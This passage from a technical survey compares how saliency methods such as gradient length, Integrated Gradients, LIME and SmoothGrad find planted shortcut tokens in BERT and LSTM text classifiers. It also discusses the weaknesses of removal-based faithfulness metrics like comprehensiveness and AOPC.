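| BERT, gradient length | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient signed mean | 0.41, 0.44, 0.42 | 0.41, 0.38, 0.41 | 0.41, 0.45, 0.44 |
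| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.41, 0.43, 0.47 |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients, zeros | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.41, 0.43, 0.47 |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients, mask token | 0.71, 0.58, 0.71 | 0.99, 0.62, 0.61 | 0.69, 0.50, 0.47 |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients, padding token | 0.79, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.28, 0.47, 0.27 | 0.36, 0.46, 0.18 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98, 0.88, 0.77 | 0.99, 0.77, 0.71 | 1.00, 0.59, 0.78 |
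| LSTM, gradient length | 0.95, 0.50, 0.51 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.37, 0.54, 0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00, 0.76, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.35, 0.81 | 1.00, 0.68, 0.88 |
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients, zeros | 1.00, 0.72, 0.83 | 0.99, 0.67, 0.80 | 1.00, 0.95, 0.95 |

On BERT, gradient length scored 0.99 or more on seven of the nine test sets. The signed mean of the same gradients scored between 0.34 and 0.46, including the version that uses probabilities. Both used the same classifier, texts and reference answer, so the whole gap comes from how each gradient is reduced to a single number.

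When the signed mean and gradient times input missed the planted token, they tended to rank it near the bottom. On the IMDB reviews with a single planted token, a random ranking has a mean rank of 120, which implies about 240 tokens per text. The signed mean put the planted token first in 41% of reviews. If it had ranked the token at random in the others, its mean rank would have been about 71, but it was 132, worse than random. In the reviews where the token didn't come first, its average rank was therefore 223. This is what one would expect if, as argued earlier, the planted token has by far the longest gradient and the signed mean is a rounding error with an arbitrary sign. The same calculation for gradient times input on BERT gives an average rank of about 257 for the misses, which must be close to the bottom (BERT splits some words, so its texts are a little longer). Both methods located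 the token but gave it the wrong sign about half the time.

Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros matches gradient times input on BERT to two decimals on all nine test sets, and raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made no difference. Bastings and colleagues note the match but don't explain it. BERT's normalisation step probably does. Suppose the code treats the sum of the word, position and segment vectors as the embedding. Moving from zeros to the input then only changes the scale of that sum, and normalisation removes scale. So $f(\alpha x) = f(x)$ for every $\alpha$ above zero (apart from a negligible constant), and differentiating both sides gives

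$$\nabla f(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \nabla f(x)$$

All the gradients along the path point the same way, so averaging a thousand of them gives the same ranking as using one. On the LSTM, which has no such step, the two methods differ. They also differ in Bartička's thesis, as expected if its code scaled only the word vectors.

The mask token is a better baseline because the path to it changes the direction of the vectors as well as their length. Its results were still worse than those of gradient length in every test except the single-token test on IMDB, where the two tied. With probabilities instead of logits, its precision on the single-token test in SST-2 dropped from 0.71 to 0.48.

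The pattern reverses on the LSTM. Gradient times input found the single token every time, while gradient length scored about 0.5 on all the two-token shortcuts. A precision of 0.5 here usually means the method found one token and ranked the other much lower. On the ordered pairs in IMDB, for example, a reader would have had to read 50 tokens down the ranking to find both. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged.

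A method that ranks "contoken" low may also be correct, because neither accuracy check proves that the classifier uses both tokens. A classifier that looked only at "#0" and "#1" would still get 100% on the synthetic texts, because "contoken" is in all of them. It would make mistakes on ordinary texts with a lone "#0", but the ordinary test set has none. This explanation doesn't fit the toxicity data, where Integrated Gradients found both tokens in nearly every text on the same LSTM, so the classifier evidently responded to both. On the IMDB reviews with a token in context, no method scored above 0.73 on the LSTM, and the reference answer there may be partly wrong.

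All these numbers come from a single training run per classifier. That matters little for a gap as large as the one between 0.41 and 0.99, but a difference of a few points between two LIME settings could disappear if the classifiers were retrained.

### An earlier test with a 12% success rate

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, planted ordinary words in the data. They altered 30% of the SST training examples, adding "dragon" to positive reviews and "lizard" to negative ones. They then counted how often each method, applied to BERT, scored one of these words highest. The rate was 12.1% for the gradient and 13.5% for Integrated Gradients, roughly twice the rate of random guessing. It was 99% for their own best method, which compares the words in the most and least influential training examples. A reader would conclude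 that saliency methods are nearly useless for finding shortcuts.

Bastings and colleagues blame the reduction, which was a signed average for both saliency methods. Pezeshkpour and colleagues chose it to keep the distinction between evidence for and against a class, and cited Atanasova and colleagues as having found it effective. But the average that worked well in that study was probably of absolute values, not signed ones.

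The reduction can't be the whole explanation, though, because the signed mean found the planted token 41% of the time in Bastings and colleagues' own test on SST-2. Unlike Bastings and colleagues, Pezeshkpour and colleagues kept the original labels. A review that called a film dreadful was already negative before they added "lizard", so the classifier could have relied on "dreadful", and a method that ranked "dreadful" first would then have been right. They report no check of how much the classifier relied on the planted words. The 12% figure therefore reflects both a bad setting and a reference answer that may have been wrong for many of the reviews, and we can't separate their effects using the published numbers.

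In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) solve the problem of redundant evidence by reassigning labels. Each example keeps its label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the opposite one. A classifier that ignores the planted feature then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. When $r = 0.5$, this limit is 50%, so a classifier that scores 97% on a thousand test texts must be using the planted feature.

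The absence of a planted feature can also be evidence. If only the positive X-rays in a dataset carry a watermark, a classifier can recognise a negative one by its empty corner, and a method that highlights that corner is correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore count as correct every place where any class could have had a planted feature. This problem hardly arises in Bastings and colleagues' data, because most of the training texts contain no planted tokens, and those texts include examples of both labels.

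Zhou and colleagues tested attention on text, where attention means the weights with which some networks combine information from different words. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The classifier, an LSTM with an attention layer, scored over 97%, but its attention weights on the articles added up to only 8.6% of the total, close to the articles' 7.9% share of the words. The average over eleven training runs was 10.3%. This is a poor result for attention as an explanation, but it may look slightly worse than it is, because the weights apply to the LSTM's internal state at each word, which also carries information from neighbouring words. For example, the weight on "beer" in "the beer" may partly reflect the use of "the".

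### What this implies for SmoothGrad

Bastings and colleagues did not test SmoothGrad, but with very little noise, a version that scores each token by the length of its gradient should find planted tokens on BERT about as reliably as gradient length does. A version that uses the signed mean should fail in the same way as the plain gradient.

We can learn very little from the planted tests at the noise levels people normally use. A planted token might survive more noise than an ordinary sentiment word, because the classifier has learned to decide on it alone. It might also survive less, because its embedding, learned from the synthetic texts, could be short or close to the other planted token's, and a little noise would then turn "#0" into "#1".

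Judging by Bartička's results, SmoothGrad times input should improve on the 0.29 to 0.59 that gradient times input achieved on BERT, but it is unclear whether it would get near 0.99. On LSTMs, gradient times input already finds the planted token whenever the shortcut is a single token, so only the two-token shortcuts leave room for improvement.

Zhou and colleagues tested SmoothGrad on photographs of birds, with random labels and planted changes such as watermarks, blurring and shifts in brightness. None of the five methods they tried consistently put nearly all of its scores in the changed region, even for classifiers with over 95% accuracy. This finding doesn't carry over to text very well, because their measure adds up the scores of thousands of pixels, so faint noise over a large background lowers the measure, whereas precision on text counts only the top one or two tokens.

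### Texts with nothing to find

A test can also use data in which no token should get a high score. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) generated randomly labelled texts of exactly 20 tokens. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another used only full stops and commas, and in the third every text was a random arrangement of different punctuation marks. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of it, ten times on each dataset, with 8,000 training texts. As expected, the classifiers did no better than chance. If a method keeps giving high scores to the same position or the same token in such texts, the labels can't explain that bias.

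For each of six methods, Kamp and colleagues recorded which token came top in every test text and turned the counts into a distribution over the 20 positions and another over the token types. They compared distributions with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap:

$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} \text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} \text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

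KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, computed here with base-2 logarithms. They built three measures from this distance.

- *Bias-cons* is the average distance between training runs of the same model. A low value means that the preference is stable from run to run.
- *Bias-agg* is the distance between a method's pooled distribution and a uniform one, in which every position or token type is equally likely.
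- *Bias-attr* is the average distance between one method's distribution and those of the other five.

The table gives Bias-agg for the plain gradient, with the average of all six methods in brackets.

| Texts made of | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token type, BERT | Token type, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stops | 0.39 (0.21) | 0.24 (0.15) | 0.04 (0.05) | 0.30 (0.15) |
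| Full stops and commas | 0.53 (0.31) | 0.66 (0.31) | 0.06 (0.04) | 0.01 (0.06) |
| Different punctuation marks | 0.44 (0.30) | 0.05 (0.06) | 0.34 (0.19) | 0.56 (0.29) |

A distance of 0.66 is very large. A method would get it by picking the first token in about 76% of the texts and spreading the rest evenly. The plain gradient on ModernBERT was strongly biased towards the first token. Integrated Gradients was more balanced across positions on the same texts but was biased towards full stops over commas. On average, ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT and more bias towards particular tokens. Kamp and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, but with only two models the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

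It is harder to tell whether this bias comes from the classifier or the saliency method. Even when a classifier is trained on random labels, its output may depend more on the first token than on the others because of its pretraining or random starting weights, and a faithful method would show that. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that Bias-agg mixes the model's bias with the method's, and they use Bias-attr to isolate the method's share. If six methods are applied to the same classifier and only one favours the first position, the classifier can't be the only cause.

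Kamp and colleagues also found that the method furthest from the others was usually the furthest from uniform. This held for position in all six combinations of model and dataset, and for token types in four. They cautiously suggest that an outlying explanation is more likely to be unreliable, but the planted tests show that this isn't a safe rule. On BERT's two-token shortcuts, gradient length differed greatly from gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and LIME, and it was the one that was right. Kamp and colleagues also don't say how they reduced their plain gradient to one score per token, so we can't tell whether its bias comes from gradient length or from a worse reduction.

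Kamp and colleagues used the same classifiers to check comprehensiveness and sufficiency on the texts made of different punctuation marks. Comprehensiveness lay between 0.00 and 0.01 for every method, and sufficiency between −0.07 and 0.00. Neither metric identified the plain gradient as unusually biased. Removing any of the tokens hardly changed the predictions, because the texts contained nothing the classifiers could rely on. The two metrics also contradict each other if taken literally, since a sufficiency near zero normally counts as excellent and a comprehensiveness near zero as terrible. They propose using such near-zero values to check the model instead, since the values correctly indicate that it has found no signal in the data.

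A second experiment used real sentences, some describing a cause and its effect and others not. Each text consisted of three sentences of the same kind, and the dataset contained all six orderings of each set of three. If one sentence dominates regardless of position, the top token should fall in each position a third of the time. Both models classified the texts almost perfectly, and the scores were much closer to uniform than on the artificial texts. On BERT, they leaned towards the last sentence, especially in texts without causal language. The artificial data may therefore exaggerate how much bias a user would see with a well-trained classifier, and bias seems to be more of a concern in texts without clear evidence.

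### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Precision on planted tokens measures whether a method highlights a shortcut when the text contains one. A developer who doesn't know what the shortcut is has a harder job. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the images of one class. To check whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to images from other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the planted class. They classed networks whose predictions switched more than 85% of the time as spurious, and those below 10% as normal.

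They then made three comparisons. For a known signal, they compared the spurious network's saliency maps with the signal's true location. For an unknown signal, they compared the spurious and normal networks' maps on clean images, because a developer who sees no difference there has no reason to worry. To measure false alarms, they compared the two networks' maps on images that contained the signal.

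Saliency methods could detect a visible spurious signal if the user knew what to look for, but did less well on the blurred background. When the signal was unknown, they didn't reliably reveal that anything was wrong. They also highlighted the signal in networks that did not use it. In a study with 200 participants, Adebayo and colleagues showed some of them SmoothGrad maps and asked whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The maps did not help participants detect the problem, even when they had been told about possible spurious signals. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic about unknown signals and proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation detect them.

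These experiments all used images, but part of the difficulty is the same with text. Saliency scores cover only the tokens in the text being explained, so a shortcut stays hidden until someone looks at a text that contains it. In a small study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, nine graduate students saw ten misclassified film reviews at a time and tried to name the planted adjectives, first names or pronouns. They could also test their own inputs on the classifier. They got 31.6% right with Integrated Gradients and 47.0% with highlighted training examples. The figure for Integrated Gradients is probably too low, since it again depends on the signed average.

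The text experiments don't show whether saliency methods raise false alarms. For the classifier trained without shortcuts, Bastings and colleagues report only accuracy, not how highly gradient length ranks "#0". If the gradient is long at any unfamiliar token, part of the 0.99 reflects only that "#0" is unfamiliar.

### Words that matter without predicting the label

*GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) constructs its reference answer from natural words. It takes 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books and rewrites each in a female, a male and a non-binary version, for example "She touches the heart of her Aunt" and "He touches the heart of his Uncle". The classifier must identify the version. Since the versions differ only in the altered words, only those words can indicate the label. A harder dataset changes only the words for the grammatical subject.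 The metric, mass accuracy, is the share of a method's total score that falls on the altered words.

Integrated Gradients did best on every version of BERT, but most methods scored below 0.25 on the harder dataset. None matched a simple baseline that scores each word by its covariance with the label, without using the classifier. Retraining or fine-tuning BERT's embeddings raised the methods' scores and left accuracy almost unchanged. On a small one-layer network trained from scratch, nearly all methods scored much higher, and gradient times input came close to the baseline.

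Wilming and colleagues favour the explanation that BERT brings gender stereotypes from its pretraining. A classifier that treats "kitchen" as a hint that the sentence is female relies on a word that has no connection with the label in this dataset. A faithful method would highlight "kitchen" and score lower for it. Mass accuracy measures whether scores fall on words associated with the label in the data, a criterion that Wilming and colleagues state openly, and not whether the method is faithful to the classifier. A method may therefore get a low score because it accurately describes a biased classifier.

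Even an ideal classifier can come into conflict with this criterion because of *suppressor variables*. These are features that have no statistical association with the label but still help a model to predict it. For example, let $y$ be 1 or −1 depending on the label, let $n$ be noise unrelated to it, and suppose the model sees

$$x_1 = y + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ recovers $y$ perfectly and needs $x_2$ to do so, although $x_2$ alone contains no information about the label. If $y = 1$ and $n = 2$, gradient times input gives $x_1$ a score of 3 and $x_2$ a score of −2. These scores describe the model exactly, but GECOBench's criterion counts only $x_1$ as correct, so the method scores 3/5 if we take absolute values.

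The same could happen in film reviews. "Sinister" may be criticism in a review of a comedy but plain description in a review of a horror film. The word "horror" might be equally common in positive and negative reviews, but a classifier could still use it to discount "sinister".

In the shortcuts planted by Bastings and colleagues, "contoken" occurs equally often with both labels, so it has no association with either. The same is true of both tokens in an ordered pair. Under the GECOBench criterion of Wilming and colleagues, a method should give these tokens no credit, whereas Bastings and colleagues require it to rank them at the top. For a developer who wants to know what the classifier uses, Bastings and colleagues are right. Wilming and colleagues concede that their definition leaves out interactions between words.

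### Are planted tokens too easy?

One objection to planted tests is that real evidence is rarely this simple. A planted token is new to the vocabulary, it always decides the label, and no other word in the text can replace it. In an ordinary review, the evidence is spread over a dozen words, several of which would be enough to decide the label. A method could therefore be excellent at finding a planted token and still be bad at ranking the importance of words like "witty" and "overlong".

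LIME's results are some evidence that planted tokens are easier to find. With only 100 altered copies of each review, it found the single planted token in 91% of the IMDB reviews on BERT, even though the reviews had more than twice that many tokens. KernelSHAP, by contrast, did not improve much on Czech news articles until it had more copies than tokens. The two methods differ in other ways, but the large effect of one token is much easier to detect from a few observations than the small effects of many tokens.

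Difficulty also changes how the methods rank. On the LSTM, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients found single tokens in the toxicity data equally well, but on the token in context they scored 0.68 and 0.95 respectively, a difference that testing only single tokens would not have shown.

Bastings and colleagues reply that such shortcuts do occur in practice, as when BERT picks up numerical ratings from film reviews, and that developers want saliency methods to find them. That is a good answer for someone looking for shortcuts, but less good for someone who wants to know how a classifier weighs up an ordinary review.

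An easy test is still useful when a method fails it. If a method can't find a token that completely determines the prediction, there is little reason to trust it with subtler evidence, at least with the same settings and the same kind of model. The signed mean and the zero baseline on BERT fail such a test. Gradient length on BERT passes, so it is a reasonable first choice for finding lexical shortcuts in that model.

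## Metrics that remove words and watch the prediction

Removal metrics score a saliency method by how the classifier's output changes when words are removed. They need no annotators or planted tokens, so researchers can run them on any classifier and text. Their weakness is that they rely on the classifier's output on texts that nobody would write.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the perturbation curve

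Let $T$ be the top-scored tokens in a text $x$, and $p_c$ the probability of the class that the classifier predicted for the full text. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p_c(x) - p_c(x \text{ without } T), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p_c(x) - p_c(T \text{ alone})$$

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.95 probability of being positive. The probability falls to 0.40 without the top-scored words and to 0.90 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.05. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good, so this explanation does well on both.

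An explanation can also score well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", an explanation that highlights only "superb" may have excellent sufficiency but near-zero comprehensiveness, because "wonderful" is enough to keep the prediction positive after "superb" is removed.

Both numbers depend on how many words count as top-scored. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) therefore averages them over several cut-offs. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, does the same at every possible cut-off. It removes the tokens one at a time in ranked order and averages the fall in the output over all $N$ steps:

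$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[ f(x) - f(x \text{ without the first } i \text{ tokens}) \big]$$

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a linear model with four features, weighted 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, that outputs 1 when all four are present. Removing the features from largest weight to smallest lowers the output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The formula in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) also counts the step at which nothing has been removed, so it gives 0.60 for the same explanation of the same model. The difference is small on long texts, but many texts in SST-2 are short.

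### The best possible score depends on the model

The perfect ranking above got only 0.75, even though nobody disputes how to rank features in a linear model. Edin and colleagues calculated the best and worst possible scores for that model and three others. The second model is also linear, but one feature has most of the weight. The third adds 0.7 if at least one feature in the first pair is present, and 0.3 if at least one in the second pair is present. The fourth adds the same amounts, but only if both features in a pair are present. The middle column of the table shows the average score over all 24 possible rankings, which is what a random ranking would get on average.

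| Toy model | Best ranking | Random ranking | Worst ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Either feature of a pair is enough | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Both features of a pair are needed | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.65 |

Random scores get 0.83 on the fourth model, while a perfect explanation of the third model could reach only 0.60. A text classifier resembles the third model when a review contains several words, any one of which is enough to decide the label.

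The third model also shows that a single ranking can't always be best on both metrics. A ranking has to start with both features of the first pair to make the output fall quickly, but with one feature from each pair to preserve the output with as few features as possible. On this model, any ranking with the best possible sufficiency gets a comprehensiveness of at most 0.43, although 0.60 is attainable.

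Real classifiers differ just as much. On very short Yelp reviews, the highest attainable AOPC averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier (RoBERTa is a retrained variant of BERT) and about 0.8 for a BERT classifier. A score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect on the first and poor on the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven papers at leading conferences that had compared such scores across models. They propose rescaling each score by the limits for that model and text:

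$$\text{normalised AOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

Trying every order is impossible for more than about a dozen tokens, so they estimate the limits with a beam search, which builds a ranking token by token and keeps only the most promising partial rankings. On BERT, the search took about a minute for a 100-token text and ten minutes for a 512-token text.

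Normalising changed the ranking of the models a good deal but changed the ranking of the saliency methods very little. Edin and colleagues measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Across five datasets and both metrics, it lay between 0.81 and 0.99 for saliency methods but fell as low as 0.25 for models. The step is therefore usually unnecessary for only comparing saliency methods, such as SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, on one classifier. Normalising also doesn't solve a deeper problem, because the search for the limits uses the same texts with missing words as the metric.

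### Is the fall due to lost evidence or to damage?

In the example at the start of this section, removing the top-scored words lowered the probability from 0.95 to 0.40, so the metric gives 0.55. Part of that fall may come from the gaps or mask tokens, which make the text out-of-distribution, rather than from lost evidence. The metric doesn't separate the two causes. If removing the same number of low-scored words lowered the probability to 0.45, the gaps or mask tokens would probably account for most of the 0.55. One remedy, covered in the next section, is to train the classifier on texts with missing words.

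In *Faithful to Whom?*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) give an example of damage in the opposite direction. They gave a classifier the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words", from a positive film review. They ranked its words with Integrated Gradients and removed them in that order, once by replacing each with an unknown-word marker and once by deleting it. The table shows the probability of the positive class.

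| Words removed so far | Replaced by a marker | Deleted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| beautiful | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| beautiful, images | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| beautiful, images, solemn | 0.717 | 0.880 |
| beautiful, images, solemn, The | 0.860 | 0.942 |
| beautiful, images, solemn, The, and | 0.948 | 0.946 |

The ranking looks sensible, but the prediction never changes. The classifier is about 95% confident that the single word "words" is positive, so even a perfect explanation of this phrase would have low comprehensiveness once enough words were removed. Comprehensiveness also depends on how the words are removed. For the same explanation, removing three words gives 0.27 with the marker and 0.11 with deletion.

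Crothers and colleagues then compared BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four datasets. Their metric, fidelity, is 1 minus the share of tokens that must be masked, in ranked order, before the predicted class changes. A text whose prediction never changes scores 0, so dividing fidelity by the share of texts whose prediction did change gives the average for those texts alone. The last two columns follow from that average.

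| Dataset | Fidelity, BERT | Fidelity, RoBERTa | Never changed, BERT | Never changed, RoBERTa | Tokens masked before a change, BERT | Tokens masked before a change, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.491 | 0.455 | 35% | 36% | 24% | 29% |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.304 | 0.118 | 9% | 86% | 67% | 16% |
| Civil Comments | 0.103 | 0.050 | 88% | 94% | 14% | 17% |
| Climate tweets | 0.678 | 0.722 | 6% | 14% | 28% | 16% |

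BERT and RoBERTa classified the Wikipedia comments as toxic or harmless with almost equal accuracy, but BERT's fidelity was more than twice as high. The gap comes entirely from the comments on which RoBERTa's prediction never changed. Where RoBERTa's prediction did change, it did so after far fewer tokens were masked than BERT's, though on a different and much smaller set of comments.

About 91% of the comments in that dataset are harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment doesn't make it toxic. RoBERTa's unchanged predictions are therefore mostly correct. BERT changed its prediction on 91% of the comments, so it must have labelled a great many harmless comments toxic once they were masked, and it scored better as a result. Crothers and colleagues also found that masking about half the tokens moved the average internal representation of these comments much further from the original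 average in BERT than in RoBERTa (0.40 against 0.15 on a cosine measure).

They conclude that such metrics are unsuitable for comparing models but still meaningful for comparing explanations of the same model. The second conclusion is a little generous, because two saliency methods applied to one classifier remove different words, and some removals damage a text more than others. Removing "not" or half of a split word may change a classifier's prediction more than removing an adjective, so a method that favours such tokens could score better because its removals do more damage to the text.

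### Why a metric favours methods that perturb text in its own way

Saliency methods also change the input, in different ways. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the classifier's behaviour around the input. The methods differ in which altered inputs they fit the linear model to, which the paper calls the neighbourhood, and in how they measure the error.

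| Method | Altered inputs it fits |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | The input plus Gaussian noise |
| Plain gradient | The same, with the noise shrinking to nothing |
| Integrated Gradients | The input scaled by a random factor between 0 and 1 |
| Gradient times input | The same, with the factor approaching 1 |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | The input with random sets of features removed |
| Occlusion | The input with one feature changed at a time |

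They prove that no explanation is best on every neighbourhood. Let $d$ be the largest error that the best linear model makes over the full range of inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another on which its largest error is at least $d$. They show this by finding an input where the explanation's error is at least $d$ and constructing a neighbourhood that contains it.

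For example, on the range from 0 to 2, the best straight-line approximation to the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ from the first section is $0.25 + x/2$, which is off by at most 0.25. At $x = 2$, SmoothGrad with little noise gives a slope of zero. This is exactly right for small changes, but a flat line at 1 is off by 1 at $x = 0$, where the test evaluates the function if it removes $x$ altogether.

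The theorem guarantees that a bad neighbourhood exists, but not that anyone would care about it, so it doesn't prove that SmoothGrad must do badly when words are deleted. Han and colleagues' experiments are better evidence. They explained a neural network that predicted life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, and then altered the features that each method had ranked lowest. If a method is good, this should leave the prediction almost unchanged. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they tested the same explanations of the same network by adding Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best.

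These data were numerical, and the mismatch may well be larger on text. Under the narrow-range assumption used earlier for BERT, noise at the 5% level has a standard deviation of 0.0175 in any single direction, while setting a typical embedding to zero moves it 1.22 in one direction. SmoothGrad therefore covers only about 1% of the distance to removal, or about 6% at the 20% noise level, and gives little information about the rest.

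A second mismatch exists even in a linear model, where distance doesn't matter. If feature $i$ has weight $w_i$ and value $x_i$, setting it to zero changes the output by $w_i x_i$, while SmoothGrad returns $w_i$. SmoothGrad therefore ranks a feature with weight 3 and value 0.1 above one with weight 1 and value 1, although removing the first feature has less than a third of the effect. Multiplying SmoothGrad by the input corrects this. A removal metric that zeroes embeddings is therefore biased toward SmoothGrad times input over plain SmoothGrad, independently of the faults of the signed mean.

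Han and colleagues advise against using methods based on continuous noise when inputs are discrete, and find none of the eight methods suitable for discrete inputs in general. Whether this advice rules out SmoothGrad on text depends on whether we treat the input as words, which are discrete, or as embeddings, which are continuous. The metrics in this section mostly treat it as words.

Later work is more pessimistic about explanations of single predictions. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) finds that common methods of producing them are uninformative about a model unless the user can already assume that the model is simple or robust. Sarpong and Commey discuss Han and colleagues' theorem alongside a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements.

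### Searching for the explanation with the best score

If comprehensiveness measures the quality of an explanation, a program could skip saliency methods and search for the word ranking with the highest comprehensiveness. Zhou and Shah ran a similar search for a RoBERTa classifier on sentences from film reviews, maximising comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. The sentences average 19 words, which gives about $10^{17}$ possible rankings, so they used a beam search that kept the 100 best partial rankings at each step.

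| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradient length | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

The three methods that delete words to compute their scores are in the top five rows, and gradient length ranks above only random scores. Gradient length is just 21% of the way from random scores to the beam search, while LIME is 89% of the way. But on BERT with planted shortcuts, gradient length usually found the decisive tokens more reliably than LIME did. The models differ, but the difference in what the tests measure is probably more important. Gradient length ignores sign, and the metric lowers its score whenever deleting a top-ranked word raises the probability.

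Zhou and Shah also prove that no method can beat occlusion on two other metrics. Occlusion scores each word by how much the output changes when that word alone is deleted. One metric checks whether deleting the top-scoring word changes the prediction, and the other correlates the scores with the effect of deleting each word separately. Occlusion does best because its scores are the same quantities that these metrics measure. Anyone can also design a metric on which a chosen method ranks first, for instance by measuring the distance to that method's own scores.

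Zhou and Shah found no strong evidence that the beam search, which tries thousands of sentences with words removed, scores well just by finding ones to which the classifier reacts oddly. The search also did well on tests with known answers, and they recommend it as a saliency method in its own right. For judging other methods, its main use is to show how much higher they could have scored. A comprehensiveness of 0.327 is hard to interpret without knowing that 0.740 was possible and that random scores get 0.218.

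### Raising the score without changing the explanation

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) changed only how a classifier behaved on incomplete texts, leaving its predictions and explanations on complete texts essentially the same. They trained a second BERT model to detect whether an input was a complete text, only the highlighted words, or a text with those words removed. The program sent complete texts to the original classifier. It reported full confidence in the predicted class when the input was only the highlighted words, and zero confidence when those words had been removed.

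The highlights were the top 10% of tokens. The table gives comprehensiveness on ERASER's film reviews and on BoolQ, its collection of yes-or-no questions.

| Highlights from | Film reviews, before | Film reviews, after | BoolQ, before | BoolQ, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
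| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on complete texts stayed the same. With the trick, random highlights scored 0.65 on the film reviews, well above what any real method scored without it.

Few people would build such a program in earnest, but the result also matters for ordinary classifiers. Training a classifier on complete texts places almost no limits on what it does with incomplete ones, so two classifiers that agree on every ordinary review can have a comprehensiveness of 0.18 and 0.89 with the same highlights. The gaps between BERT and RoBERTa may be a milder, unintended case of the same effect. This is less of a problem when comparing two saliency methods on one ordinary classifier, because the classifier's untrained behaviour is the same for both.

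Hsia and colleagues also gamed EVAL-X, a metric that tests the highlighted words on a separate model trained on randomly masked texts. They chose highlights that encoded the label. For example, an explanation could highlight a full stop whenever the prediction is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. A model that has learned this code can recover every prediction from the highlights, even though they don't explain any of the predictions.

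### Keeping each word with a probability

Soft metrics are meant to reduce the damage by removing words less abruptly. In the version that Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024, each token's score $s_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and serves as a probability. The program keeps the token's embedding with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero, then repeats this with new random draws and averages the results. The metric needs no cut-off, and it takes into account the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

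Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the model's original output probabilities and those for the altered text, and $\Delta_0$ the same distance when every embedding is zero. The soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness are

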